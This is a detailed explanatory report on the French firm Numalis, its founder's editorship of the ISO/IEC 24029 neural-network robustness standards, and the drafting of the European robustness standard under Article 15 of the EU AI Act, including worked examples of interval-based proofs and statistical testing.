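# Numalis and the European standards for the EU AI Act

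## What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems, and how standards give it effect

Numalis is a software company in Montpellier, France, that analyses how neural networks behave when something disturbs their inputs. Arnault Ioualalen founded it in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his PhD supervisor. According to Numalis' *Ensuring technology serves society’s best interests*, the original aim was to make critical avionics code calculate more accurately. In an undated slide deck, Numalis counts 23 full-time staff, three quarters of them engineers or PhDs, and lists partners and clients in aeronautics and defence. Its main product, Saimple, measures the robustness of machine-learning models and explains their outputs. Ioualalen, the chief executive, edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards on neural-network robustness and, according to a company profile by World AI Cannes, works in committees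 of AFNOR, the French national standards body.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which came into force on 1 August 2024, gives this work its commercial interest. The Act bans a few practices, regulates most systems lightly, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can fall into that category. First, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product already requires an outside check. Second, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, unless it poses no significant risk. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (whoever develops it, or has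 it developed, and markets it under its own name) must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and complete a conformity assessment.

Much of Numalis's clientele works in fields that the Act's high-risk requirements do not fully cover. Article 2 exempts systems that serve exclusively military or defence purposes. In civil aviation, the requirements apply only indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

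### Article 15: accuracy and robustness

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level" of all three and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. The robustness requirement is less specific. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its surroundings, and the provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, the provider must also keep biased outputs from feeding back into later inputs.

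The Act covers deliberate attacks in a separate paragraph on cybersecurity. These include tampering with training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity is more legal than mathematical. A change to an image falls under robustness if it comes from a dirty lens and under cybersecurity if it comes from an attacker, but how far the image can change before a classifier gives a different answer is much the same question in both cases.

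Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, no size of disturbance that a system must withstand and no specific test. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to "encourage". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in these provisions. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers both exam marking and border control. In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre doubts that even technical standards can prescribe accuracy thresholds, or a way of measuring robustness, for every high-risk system. It expects them instead to govern how a provider chooses its metrics, thresholds and test conditions, and what evidence must support the choice. If that is right, most providers will still have to set and justify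 their own figures even after a robustness standard is finished.

### From the Commission's request to a draft

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request from the Commission. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission sent its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations that share the work. The Act's text was not yet final. The organisations had until April 2025, but in September 2024 they reported significant delays, and on 23 June 2025 the Commission repealed the request and issued a new one, C(2025) 3871.

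The European Commission's new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate entries. Sources disagree on the deadline. The circulating text of the decision gives 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after its date. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee distributed by the Council's secretariat, gives August 2026. The committee evidently worked to the later date, since it projected its first standards for the second half of 2026. The request lapses on 28 February 2027.

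The decision defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task for which its makers designed it, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. The standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their accuracy metrics and levels. The decision's two sentences on robustness amount to an instruction to cover everything in Article 15(4). Its general conditions require standards to include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Standards may draw on international ISO and IEC texts only if those are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. A clause that merely refers the reader to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirement.

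That last condition matters for Numalis because the ISO/IEC 24029 series is an obvious source for a European robustness standard, but merely citing it would not be enough. The European Commission has already asked for a new European standard on quality management because the goals and definitions of the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act, as it explains in its published answers on AI standards.

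### Who drafts and who votes

The drafting committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. To take part, a company's expert must apply through a national standards body, which for a French firm is AFNOR, and can then join the European working groups that draft the text. According to JTC 21's slides, participants come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs. Many of the experts are new to standards drafting, which the slides list among the things the committee has to manage. Commission officials attend as counsellors and observers, and comment on whether a draft fits the request, but they do not draft.

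When a draft is mature, it goes to public enquiry. The national standards bodies run the consultation in their own countries, and anyone may comment. These bodies also vote on the draft, because they are the members of CEN. Companies and individual experts are not members, so Numalis has no vote of its own. It can influence a text by proposing wording in a working group and by persuading the other French participants, whose common position AFNOR carries into the comments and the ballot. Numalis's participation shows that it has access to the process and probably expertise, but outsiders cannot tell from this who contributed which sentences, or whether the committee agreed with the company on any particular point.

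Outsiders have few ways to follow the drafting of the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national body for details. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, has complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission ensures that the process is transparent, inclusive and accountable. Pressure to finish the standards quickly works against openness. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to publish the key AI standards sooner.

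### Publication, citation and the presumption of conformity

After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the text as a European standard, with the prefix EN. The standard has no special effect under the AI Act until the Commission cites its reference in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission reviews the substance and cites the standard only if it finds that it reflects the law properly. Each harmonised standard has an annex, known as Annex Z, that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act and has to list whatever the standard leaves uncovered.

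Under Article 40, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page, a system that conforms to standards the Commission has cited has a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to show that it falls short. A robustness standard can give a presumption only about robustness, so data governance and human oversight would each need its own standard. Drafts give no presumption, and neither do international standards as such or published European standards that the Commission has not cited. The JRC adds that a document made up only of guidance and recommendations cannot support one either.

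Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that applies none has to show directly that its system meets the Act's requirements. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need to check it. Annex IV, which lists what the documentation must contain, calls for a detailed description of the provider's own solutions where it has applied no harmonised standards. For robustness, this means stating which disturbances the system will meet in use, how the provider tested for them, what the results were and why that level of robustness is appropriate. Evidence from a tool such as Saimple or from ordinary statistical tests could be included, but neither would carry a presumption of conformity. Article 41 also allows the Commission to set "common specifications" of its own, which can take the place of missing standards in the rules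 on conformity assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page.

### Who checks the system

Article 43 settles who carries out the conformity assessment, and here the absence of standards has quite different effects on different systems.

Providers of systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III assess their own compliance, under a procedure called internal control. No notified body takes part, whether or not standards exist. A maker of recruitment software with no robustness standard to follow still assesses its own system, but it lacks the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would give, and an authority may later disagree with its assessment.

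Biometric systems, in point 1, are the exception. The text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page lets a provider choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. It loses the choice, and must go to a notified body, in any of these cases:

- harmonised standards do not exist and common specifications are not available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
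- common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them;
- the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, in which case the duty extends only to the restricted part.

Where neither standards nor common specifications exist, a notified body must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority does this instead. Article 43 ties the choice between internal and outside assessment to showing compliance with the whole set of requirements, so a provider would probably need standards for the other articles as well as one for robustness to have that choice.

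AI in regulated products follows the procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. Some of those laws allow a manufacturer to forgo assessment by an outside body if it applies harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3), as amended in 2026, manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI keep that option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in the AI Act's list. If a standard is late, they may have to pay for an assessment they would otherwise have avoided. Jacobs and colleagues at the German Accreditation Body, writing before the amendment, argued that relying on procedures from other product laws produces a risk classification that takes too little account of dangers specific to AI. Machinery is no longer in this group of products, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into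 the machinery rules by August 2028.

### The dates after July 2026

Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's recitals, the reasons for the change include delays in the standards, in guidance and in setting up national authorities.

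The Commission had proposed that the obligations apply within six or twelve months of its decision confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the proposal, they would have applied by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, whether or not standards were ready. Parliament and Council rejected the link to standards and settled on fixed dates. The duties in Article 15 will therefore apply on schedule even if the European robustness standard, still a draft, is not ready.

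Some systems have more time to comply. If a provider has lawfully placed one unit of a given type and model on the market before the relevant date, it may place more units on the market without new obligations until the design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

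## Before the AI Act: the ISO/IEC robustness standards that Numalis edits

The ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses how to measure a neural network's robustness and what evidence can support a claim about it, both of which Article 15 leaves open. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the series jointly. The first part came out in March 2021, a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

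### What an editor can decide

Numalis describes Ioualalen as the editor of every document in the series, responsible for helping to reach international consensus on them. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) also lists him as editor of all three parts. Filip leads the working group on trustworthiness in SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. In the same week as the report, SC 42 re-appointed Ioualalen as editor of Part 3 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024).

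Editors of a standard turn the experts' contributions into draft clauses, suggest how to answer comments from national standards bodies, and write the agreed changes into the next version. They have some influence, because wording that nobody challenges tends to stay, but they cannot add a clause that the group has rejected or drop one that it has agreed to.

National delegations make the larger decisions. At that October 2024 meeting they changed the scope and title of documents, moved deadlines and chose which proposed projects to put to a ballot. Consensus did not require unanimity, and SC 42 adopted six of the resolutions over the United Kingdom's objections. At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve a draft standard, and ISO applies the same threshold to the final draft.

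An editor also depends on other people's contributions. Filip reported in 2024 that Part 3 was moving more slowly than expected. The group had cancelled two project meetings because it received too few contributions, and the committee had moved the project to a 36-month schedule.

Ioualalen has a commercial interest in the subject, since Numalis specialises in formal methods, the topic of Part 2. But the series does not obviously favour his company. Part 2 also covers techniques that Numalis does not rely on, and Part 3 is about statistical methods. In its slides, Numalis labels these methods "testing" and its own "proving".

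### The three parts and their status

Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and sets no requirements. It defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances" and sorts assessment methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on test data. Formal methods prove a property over a whole range of inputs. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement. Part 1 advises evaluators to combine these methods, because each gives only a partial indication of robustness.

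It also calls for a precise goal before testing starts. A goal such as "robust to inputs unlike the training data" is too vague, because the same network could pass or fail completely depending on which inputs the tester picks.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (August 2023), is a full international standard on formal methods and contains requirements. SC 42 prepared it with JTC 21, the European committee. Numalis's website dates Parts 1 and 2 to 2019 and 2021, about two years too early in each case.

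Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft. The text sent to national bodies, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is dated 8 December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. In June 2026 ISO still listed Part 3 at that stage, which does not show whether the draft passed. The 2024 schedule allowed until August 2026 for publication.

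All three parts concern neural networks only. The working group has considered a further part on other kinds of AI, but in October 2024 it decided that the proposal needed more work, and the part is not on ISO's June 2026 list. Article 15 applies equally to other kinds of AI, such as a credit-scoring system built from decision trees.

### Tying a claim to a domain of use

Under Part 2, any claim that a network is robust has to specify the domain of use in which it applies. The developer has to describe this domain through clearly defined attributes and should set limits on them in the robustness specification. For example, the domain of a system that captures faces might require faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with more than 70% of the face visible, and performance may decline when the camera is more than 30 degrees above the face. Attributes could also be non-numerical, such as the words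 in a sentence for a language system.

Most proofs cover much less than the whole domain. A *local* property concerns the surroundings of one sample input. For example, a developer might prove that a network still recognises a particular picture of a car after any rotation of up to 5 degrees, but the proof does not cover any other picture in the dataset. A *global* property holds for all possible inputs, but it is harder to specify. Global properties work best where each input has a meaning of its own, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft in a collision-avoidance system. A single pixel has no such meaning, so it is hard to define which combinations of pixels count as valid images.

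Part 2 gives developers four kinds of property to check.

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs vary within a stated range. For a classifier, this means checking whether the same decision holds for every input in the range. A developer can fix the range in advance or look for the largest one in which the decision holds. ISO/IEC (2023) points out that this requires someone to know what the output should be. The developer must also state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property expected, so a claim of "94% stable" without those details would not meet the standard.

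**Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. It suits networks that estimate a quantity. A developer might require that a predicted temperature move by no more than two degrees when a sensor reading drifts by 1%. According to a note to the published definition, a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when a change in the input is informative. This contradicts the definition itself. The ISO/IEC draft of 2022 was correct on this point, so the error seems to have been introduced during editing.

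**Relevance** ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. If a network identifies vehicles, a reviewer can check whether the most influential pixels are on a sensible feature, such as the wheels. This helps show that the network is right for the right reasons. Relevance is less objective than the first two properties, because two networks can produce very different rankings that experts find equally acceptable. Part 2 suggests settling disagreements by a procedure such as a vote.

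**Reachability** applies to a network that controls something over many steps. The developer checks whether the system can ever end up in a given set of states, such as a collision between two aircraft. This requires a model of how the surroundings respond to each action, and the result is only as reliable as that model.

None of these is the same as robustness. ISO/IEC warns in Part 1 that neither stability nor robustness guarantees the other. A classifier that labels every image "car", for instance, is perfectly stable but useless.

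### Proof by abstract interpretation

Testing every disturbed version of an input is impossible even for small disturbances. If each of an image's 1,000 brightness values can go up by one step, go down by one step or stay the same, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible images. Formal methods analyse the whole set at once. In the Part 2 procedure, the analyst writes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

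Abstract interpretation, the technique that Numalis illustrates in its slides with a picture of a runway, works in three steps:

1. Enclose all the disturbed inputs in one simple geometric shape.
2. Push the shape through the network layer by layer. Wherever the exact result would be too complicated, replace it with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it.
3. Check whether every point in the final shape gives the same class. If so, the class is guaranteed for every disturbed input.

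The simplest shape is a box, which records only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. A network with two inputs is enough to see how this works. Let x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, and let a disturbance move each of them up or down by at most d. The network calculates two intermediate values:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

ReLU, a common function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network still predicts the original class as long as the margin m = h2 − h1 is positive. Without disturbance, m is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

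| Quantity | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| h1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| h2 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Guaranteed lower bound on m | 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 |
| True minimum of m | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At d = 0.1 the lower bound is positive, which proves that no disturbance of that size can change the class. At d = 0.3 the lower bound is negative, so the proof fails, but the class still cannot change because the true minimum is 0.4.

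The bound is too pessimistic because the box lets h1 and h2 vary independently. The worst case of −0.2 requires h1 at its highest, which needs x1 = 1.3, and h2 at its lowest, which needs x1 = 0.7, but no single input can have both values. A failed proof therefore does not mean that the network is unsafe. In this network, intervals can prove stability only for d below 0.25, although the class holds for any d below 0.5. A developer who reported 0.25 as the network's limit would understate its robustness by half.

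More computation can close the gap. If, for d = 0.3, the analyst splits the range of x1 into two halves, from 0.7 to 1.0 and from 1.0 to 1.3, and analyses each separately, the lower bound is 0.1 in both, which is a proof. This takes two calculations instead of one, but halving the range of every input would take 2 to the power of 1,000 calculations for a network with 1,000 inputs. Other shapes track how the quantities depend on one another, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computing time.

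Part 2 states that formal methods apply to all types of neural network but acknowledges that they can have trouble with scale. It identifies self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate the parts of an input to one another, as the hardest component to verify. Large language models are transformers, so this difficulty considerably restricts the use of formal methods in practice.

### Evidence from testing

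A statistical test does not depend on the network's internal structure. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 inputs independently and at random from the conditions of use, and the network handles all of them correctly. If the network failed on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

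This is useful evidence, and it covers a range of conditions instead of only inputs close to one image. But a rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The figure also holds only for the distribution the developer sampled. If strong glare affects one image in 10,000, a set of 3,000 has roughly a three-in-four chance of containing no such image. Random sampling also does not imitate an attacker, who looks for the rare input that makes the system fail.

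The draft of Part 3 describes several ways to organise such tests. A developer can measure how far performance drops between normal and altered data, or apply one specific disturbance many times and count the failures. With a text classifier, for instance, the tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and counts how often the output changes. ISO/IEC also distinguishes conditions inside the intended domain from those outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. Developers have to test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.

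The same draft compares the two kinds of evidence. Formal methods can be *sound*, meaning what they prove is true, but may be *incomplete*, meaning they fail to prove some things that are true. The interval calculation at d = 0.3 is an example of incompleteness. Statistical methods are not sound, but they can explore the input space more widely and find actual failures.

### What neither method settles

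A proof of stability shows that a network's answer does not change, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network mistakes a runway for a road, an analyst could prove that it will keep making the mistake under any slight change in brightness. The proof applies only to the network that the analyst examined. Developers often reduce a network's numerical precision to fit it onto particular hardware, and the Part 3 draft recommends checking afterwards that the network still meets its thresholds.

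Disturbances that nobody specified are a bigger problem, because neither proof nor testing covers them. The developer of a runway detector may specify noise, blur and changes in brightness, prove stability against all of them and pass every test, yet have no evidence about how the detector handles snow on the runway. The Part 3 draft states that no exhaustive list of ways to specify such circumstances is possible, because they depend so much on the use. Under the draft, developers start by breaking the domain down into conditions such as weather and lighting, then add disturbances found in real data. After release, they must regularly collect representative data and test the network again. This will catch some omissions, but often only after the system has encountered the disturbance in use.

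The series also does not specify how much robustness is enough. The Part 3 draft requires developers to set and justify thresholds for the drop in performance, the share of failed tests or the probability of a violation, but it gives no figures. Two companies could follow the same method on similar products, choose different thresholds and both report that their network is robust.

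## Writing the European robustness standard, 2021 to 2026

JTC 21 could have met the Commission's request on robustness by adopting the ISO/IEC 24029 series unchanged. It adopted Part 1 as a European technical report in 2023, but a technical report sets no requirements, so the committee still needed a standard and had little material for one. Its status dashboard for August 2024 describes the subject as "the frontier of research at the moment". The dashboard is an annex to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) bulletin that a JTC 21 task group reviews.

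JTC 21 usually builds on international texts to save time and avoid diverging from them. But in 2024 it declined to develop its standards on trustworthiness and risk management jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context". European experts would therefore write the robustness requirements, and Ioualalen's editorship of the ISO/IEC series gave him no formal authority over them.

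### Numalis's part in the committees

The dashboard is the best outside evidence of Numalis's role. It lists Ioualalen as editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 items on JTC 21's work programme: the planned European adoption of Part 2, the draft of Part 3, and a possible extension to other kinds of AI. All three belonged to WG 3, the engineering working group. The trustworthiness framework belonged to WG 4, which handles foundational and societal aspects, and its editor was Piercosma Bisconti.

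Numalis reports that Ioualalen also "actively contributes" to the framework, especially on robustness. On the same web page, Numalis describes the AI Act as voted on but not yet in force, so the claim probably dates from the first half of 2024, before the committee divided and redrafted the text. The source for his work in AFNOR committees, the usual route into JTC 21 for French experts, is the World AI Cannes company profile.

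Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. According to the European Ombudsman, participants in JTC 21 receive its minutes and attendance lists, but the Commission has refused to share the minutes more widely, citing data protection and copyright. Drafts stay confidential until public enquiry. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

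A robustness specialist would plausibly have been influential in JTC 21, which was short of them. StandICT.eu's undated public call, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, said that the committee was "urgently looking for experts" in both subjects. In November 2025 Commission officials blamed the delays to the AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's December newsletter. The committee had only 195 eligible participants when it surveyed them that year, and presumably few of them knew as much about the ISO/IEC series as its editor. But there is no public record of what Ioualalen proposed or which of his proposals the group accepted.

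### From one framework to five parts

The framework began as a single document. DIN, the German standards body, gives a start date of 9 April 2024 on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. The page describes general requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular domains. The document had to cover five items in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

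ETUC reported in April 2025 that JTC 21 had sent a provisional draft to the Commission in February and had since received a preliminary assessment. WG 4 then divided the document because some subjects were further along than others. Logging, transparency and human oversight went into Part 1, while Part 2 took accuracy and robustness, which were "less advanced" according to ETUC's September 2025 newsletter.

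In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft that passes its public enquiry to be published without a further vote. Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about these decisions, ETUC reported in November, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response.

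Part 2 then seemed close to public enquiry. The December schedule gave a start date of 11 February 2026. On 28 and 30 January, WG 4 dealt with the last requests to reconsider comments, and it planned to send its final version to the Commission in February, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The Commission had decided to assess every requested standard before enquiry instead of waiting until the end.

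The series changed again over the following months. By 11 March 2026 the Serbian standards institute (ISS) listing, *AI trustworthiness framework*, included a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. In July a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed three parts, none on accuracy or robustness. DIN then recorded separate projects for accuracy and robustness, both starting on 4 August 2026.

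| Date | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | Accuracy and robustness | | | |
| July 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight | | |
| August 2026 | Logging | Transparency | Human oversight | Accuracy | Robustness |

JTC 21 has not publicly explained the second division. It may have wanted to let the more advanced subjects go ahead, as it did in 2025. The five parts also now match the five items in the Commission's request, in the same order, which would let the Commission assess and cite each one separately. Neither explanation accounts for what happened to the draft of February 2026. One guess is that the Commission found it inadequate, as it did the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, which the drafting team then had to rewrite.

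The experts had a joint text on accuracy and robustness by January, so they already had material to work from before the August start date. DIN's start dates seem to be administrative, since it has given both 15 May 2025 and 9 September 2025 for the same Part 2 project.

The new numbering is easy to get wrong. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the description below is about transparency. In its guide to robustness, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, singles out prEN 18229-2 as a technical reference to watch. A provider who looked up that number at the end of 2026 would probably find a draft on transparency.

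The logging draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. People in Germany could comment on the human oversight draft until 7 October. By early December, no public sign had appeared that Part 5 had reached the same stage.

### EN 18286 as a guide to timing

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only standard for the AI Act known to have gone through the whole process. Its working group agreed unanimously on the text on 14 October 2025. The national standards bodies then rejected the draft at public enquiry. It fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population-weighted vote, and it drew 1,288 comments. The editor prepared a response to each comment, and the group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 to settle the disputed ones.

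The revised text came out in July as the first standard in support of the Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), exactly a year after the working group's agreement.

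At the same pace, WG 4 would have needed to agree on a robustness text by about 2 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the high-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III. A draft that passed its first enquiry could move faster. But quality management was a familiar subject with an international standard to learn from, and robustness is harder to turn into requirements that an auditor can check. The rules don't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028, so a standard is more likely to be ready in time for those manufacturers.

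The Commission's request expires sooner, on 28 February 2027. Part 5 is very unlikely to be finished by then, since the enquiry on EN 18286 closed more than three months after the working group agreed on the text. The Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue another one.

The national bodies rejected the quality management draft even though every expert present in the working group had accepted it. So even if Numalis persuaded all of WG 4 to accept its approach to robustness, the text could still change considerably afterwards.

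### Numalis's positions and the plan for Part 5

Numalis argues that organisational measures alone cannot deal with robustness or explainability, because both depend on the technical workings of the model. This is a reasonable reading of Article 15, which mentions technical and organisational measures together. A human reviewer may catch some of a fragile classifier's mistakes, but this does not measure how much disturbance the classifier can withstand. Numalis, which sells testing tools, concludes that providers need such tools, but a provider's own test scripts would also be technical evidence.

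Numalis's slides contrast "testing" with "proving", which suggests the company also thinks a provider should back up its accuracy scores with proofs. Suppose a classifier labels 9,700 of 10,000 test images correctly, and a formal method proves for 8,200 of those that no change in brightness within a stated range can alter the answer. The provider can then report that accuracy on this test set would stay between 82% and 97% even if every image underwent the worst permitted change, whereas the accuracy score alone gives only the upper figure.

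Separate standards for accuracy and robustness could make this kind of combined evidence harder to produce. Robustness means maintaining performance, so a provider needs the accuracy metric from Part 4 before it can measure a loss of performance under Part 5. If the two parts defined metrics differently, the results would be incompatible. Large models are also difficult to verify, so a general requirement for proofs would be impractical.

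As for the content of the European text, Numalis expects its robustness requirements to "heavily rely" on ISO/IEC 24029. This implies a division of labour in which the European standard states what a provider has to show and the ISO/IEC series supplies the methods. A company that sells in several regions could then reuse much of its testing. There are some obstacles, though:

- Part 5 needs substantial requirements of its own, because the Commission does not accept bare references.
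- The ISO/IEC series covers only neural networks, and in 2024 JTC 21 had not decided whether it needed the extension to other kinds of AI.
- European adoption is incomplete. The list of documents JTC 21 had published by May 2025, which ETUC reproduced, includes Part 1 of the series but not Part 2, the one on formal methods.

The fullest public description of the planned standard is close to what Numalis expected. Ilyes Azouani gives it in *AI robustness and accuracy in support of the AI standardisation request*, a profile on the website of StandICT.eu, which funds his work on Part 5. He contributes to WG 4 and directs an AI testing laboratory at another French company. As he describes Part 5, a provider would define the domain of use, test edge and corner cases, and set thresholds for stability and sensitivity according to how much risk is acceptable. The methods would come from ISO/IEC 24029.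 Deliberate attacks would fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282.

For example, the provider of software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 might define its domain of use as typed CVs in French or German, up to four pages long, with at most 2% of the words misspelt. If a difference of three points could decide who gets an interview, the provider might require that spelling mistakes within the 2% limit change a score by less than three points. A four-page CV would be an edge case, and a four-page CV with 2% of its words misspelt would be a corner case.

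Deriving thresholds from acceptable risk would fill a gap in the ISO/IEC series, which leaves the figures to developers. It would also make Part 5 dependent on the risk management standard, prEN 18228, which was still a draft in July 2026. Azouani expects the split from cybersecurity to prevent duplicate evaluations. That may be optimistic, because the calculations for accidents and attacks are so similar.

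Domain of use, stability and sensitivity are terms from Part 2 of the series that Ioualalen edits. This does not prove that Numalis wrote them into the European draft. The terms have been in a published standard since 2023, JTC 21 prefers to reuse international work where it can, and any member of WG 4 could have proposed them. Azouani's account is also a forecast by someone whose laboratory would benefit from a larger testing market. The text may change before anyone outside the committee sees it.

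### One standard for every kind of system

A more basic objection is that no general standard can be specific enough about robustness. A system is robust only in certain respects, against certain disturbances and in certain environments, which all depend on its purpose, data and type of model. Blur, for example, matters for a camera at a border gate but not for a credit score. A standard that covers both has to leave the choice of disturbances, tests and metrics to the provider, so it could add little to Article 15 except paperwork.

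Defining a domain of use partly addresses this objection, because the provider has to describe the environment and others can see the limits of the evidence. An employer that receives scanned CVs, for example, could see that tests on typed CVs do not cover them. An authority could compare the domain with the provider's advertising claims.

But the provider defines the domain, and a test over a narrow domain is easier to pass. The provider of the scoring software could test it on random typing errors and overlook the mistakes typical of people who learned French as adults, even though their CVs fall within the stated domain. The provider also has to decide what should stay the same, such as each applicant's score or the ranking. If two applicants are one point apart, a shift of less than three points can still reverse their order.

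Defining a domain of use also does not determine what kind of evidence is good enough for a given model. With the same domain and threshold, one provider might prove its result for a small neural network, while another could only run statistical tests on a large language model. Both could report meeting the threshold, although the proof is much stronger evidence within the range it covers.

More specific standards could supply some of the missing detail. JTC 21 is already doing this for accuracy. It has a draft on evaluating computer vision (prEN 18281) and another, developed jointly with ISO/IEC, on evaluating language processing (ISO/IEC 23282). Similar standards for robustness could list the disturbances that matter for each task and describe how to test for them. ISO/IEC 24029 does not do this systematically, because it is organised by method.

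The trustworthiness framework originally had a similar aim. According to its first project description, it would provide a method for adapting the general requirements to particular domains and applications. In autumn 2025, JTC 21 approved a scope for accuracy and robustness that lists only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, in a document that is not specific to any sector. If Part 5 keeps to that scope, providers may have to work out most of the adaptation themselves.

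## Selling help with AI Act conformity, 2024 to 2026

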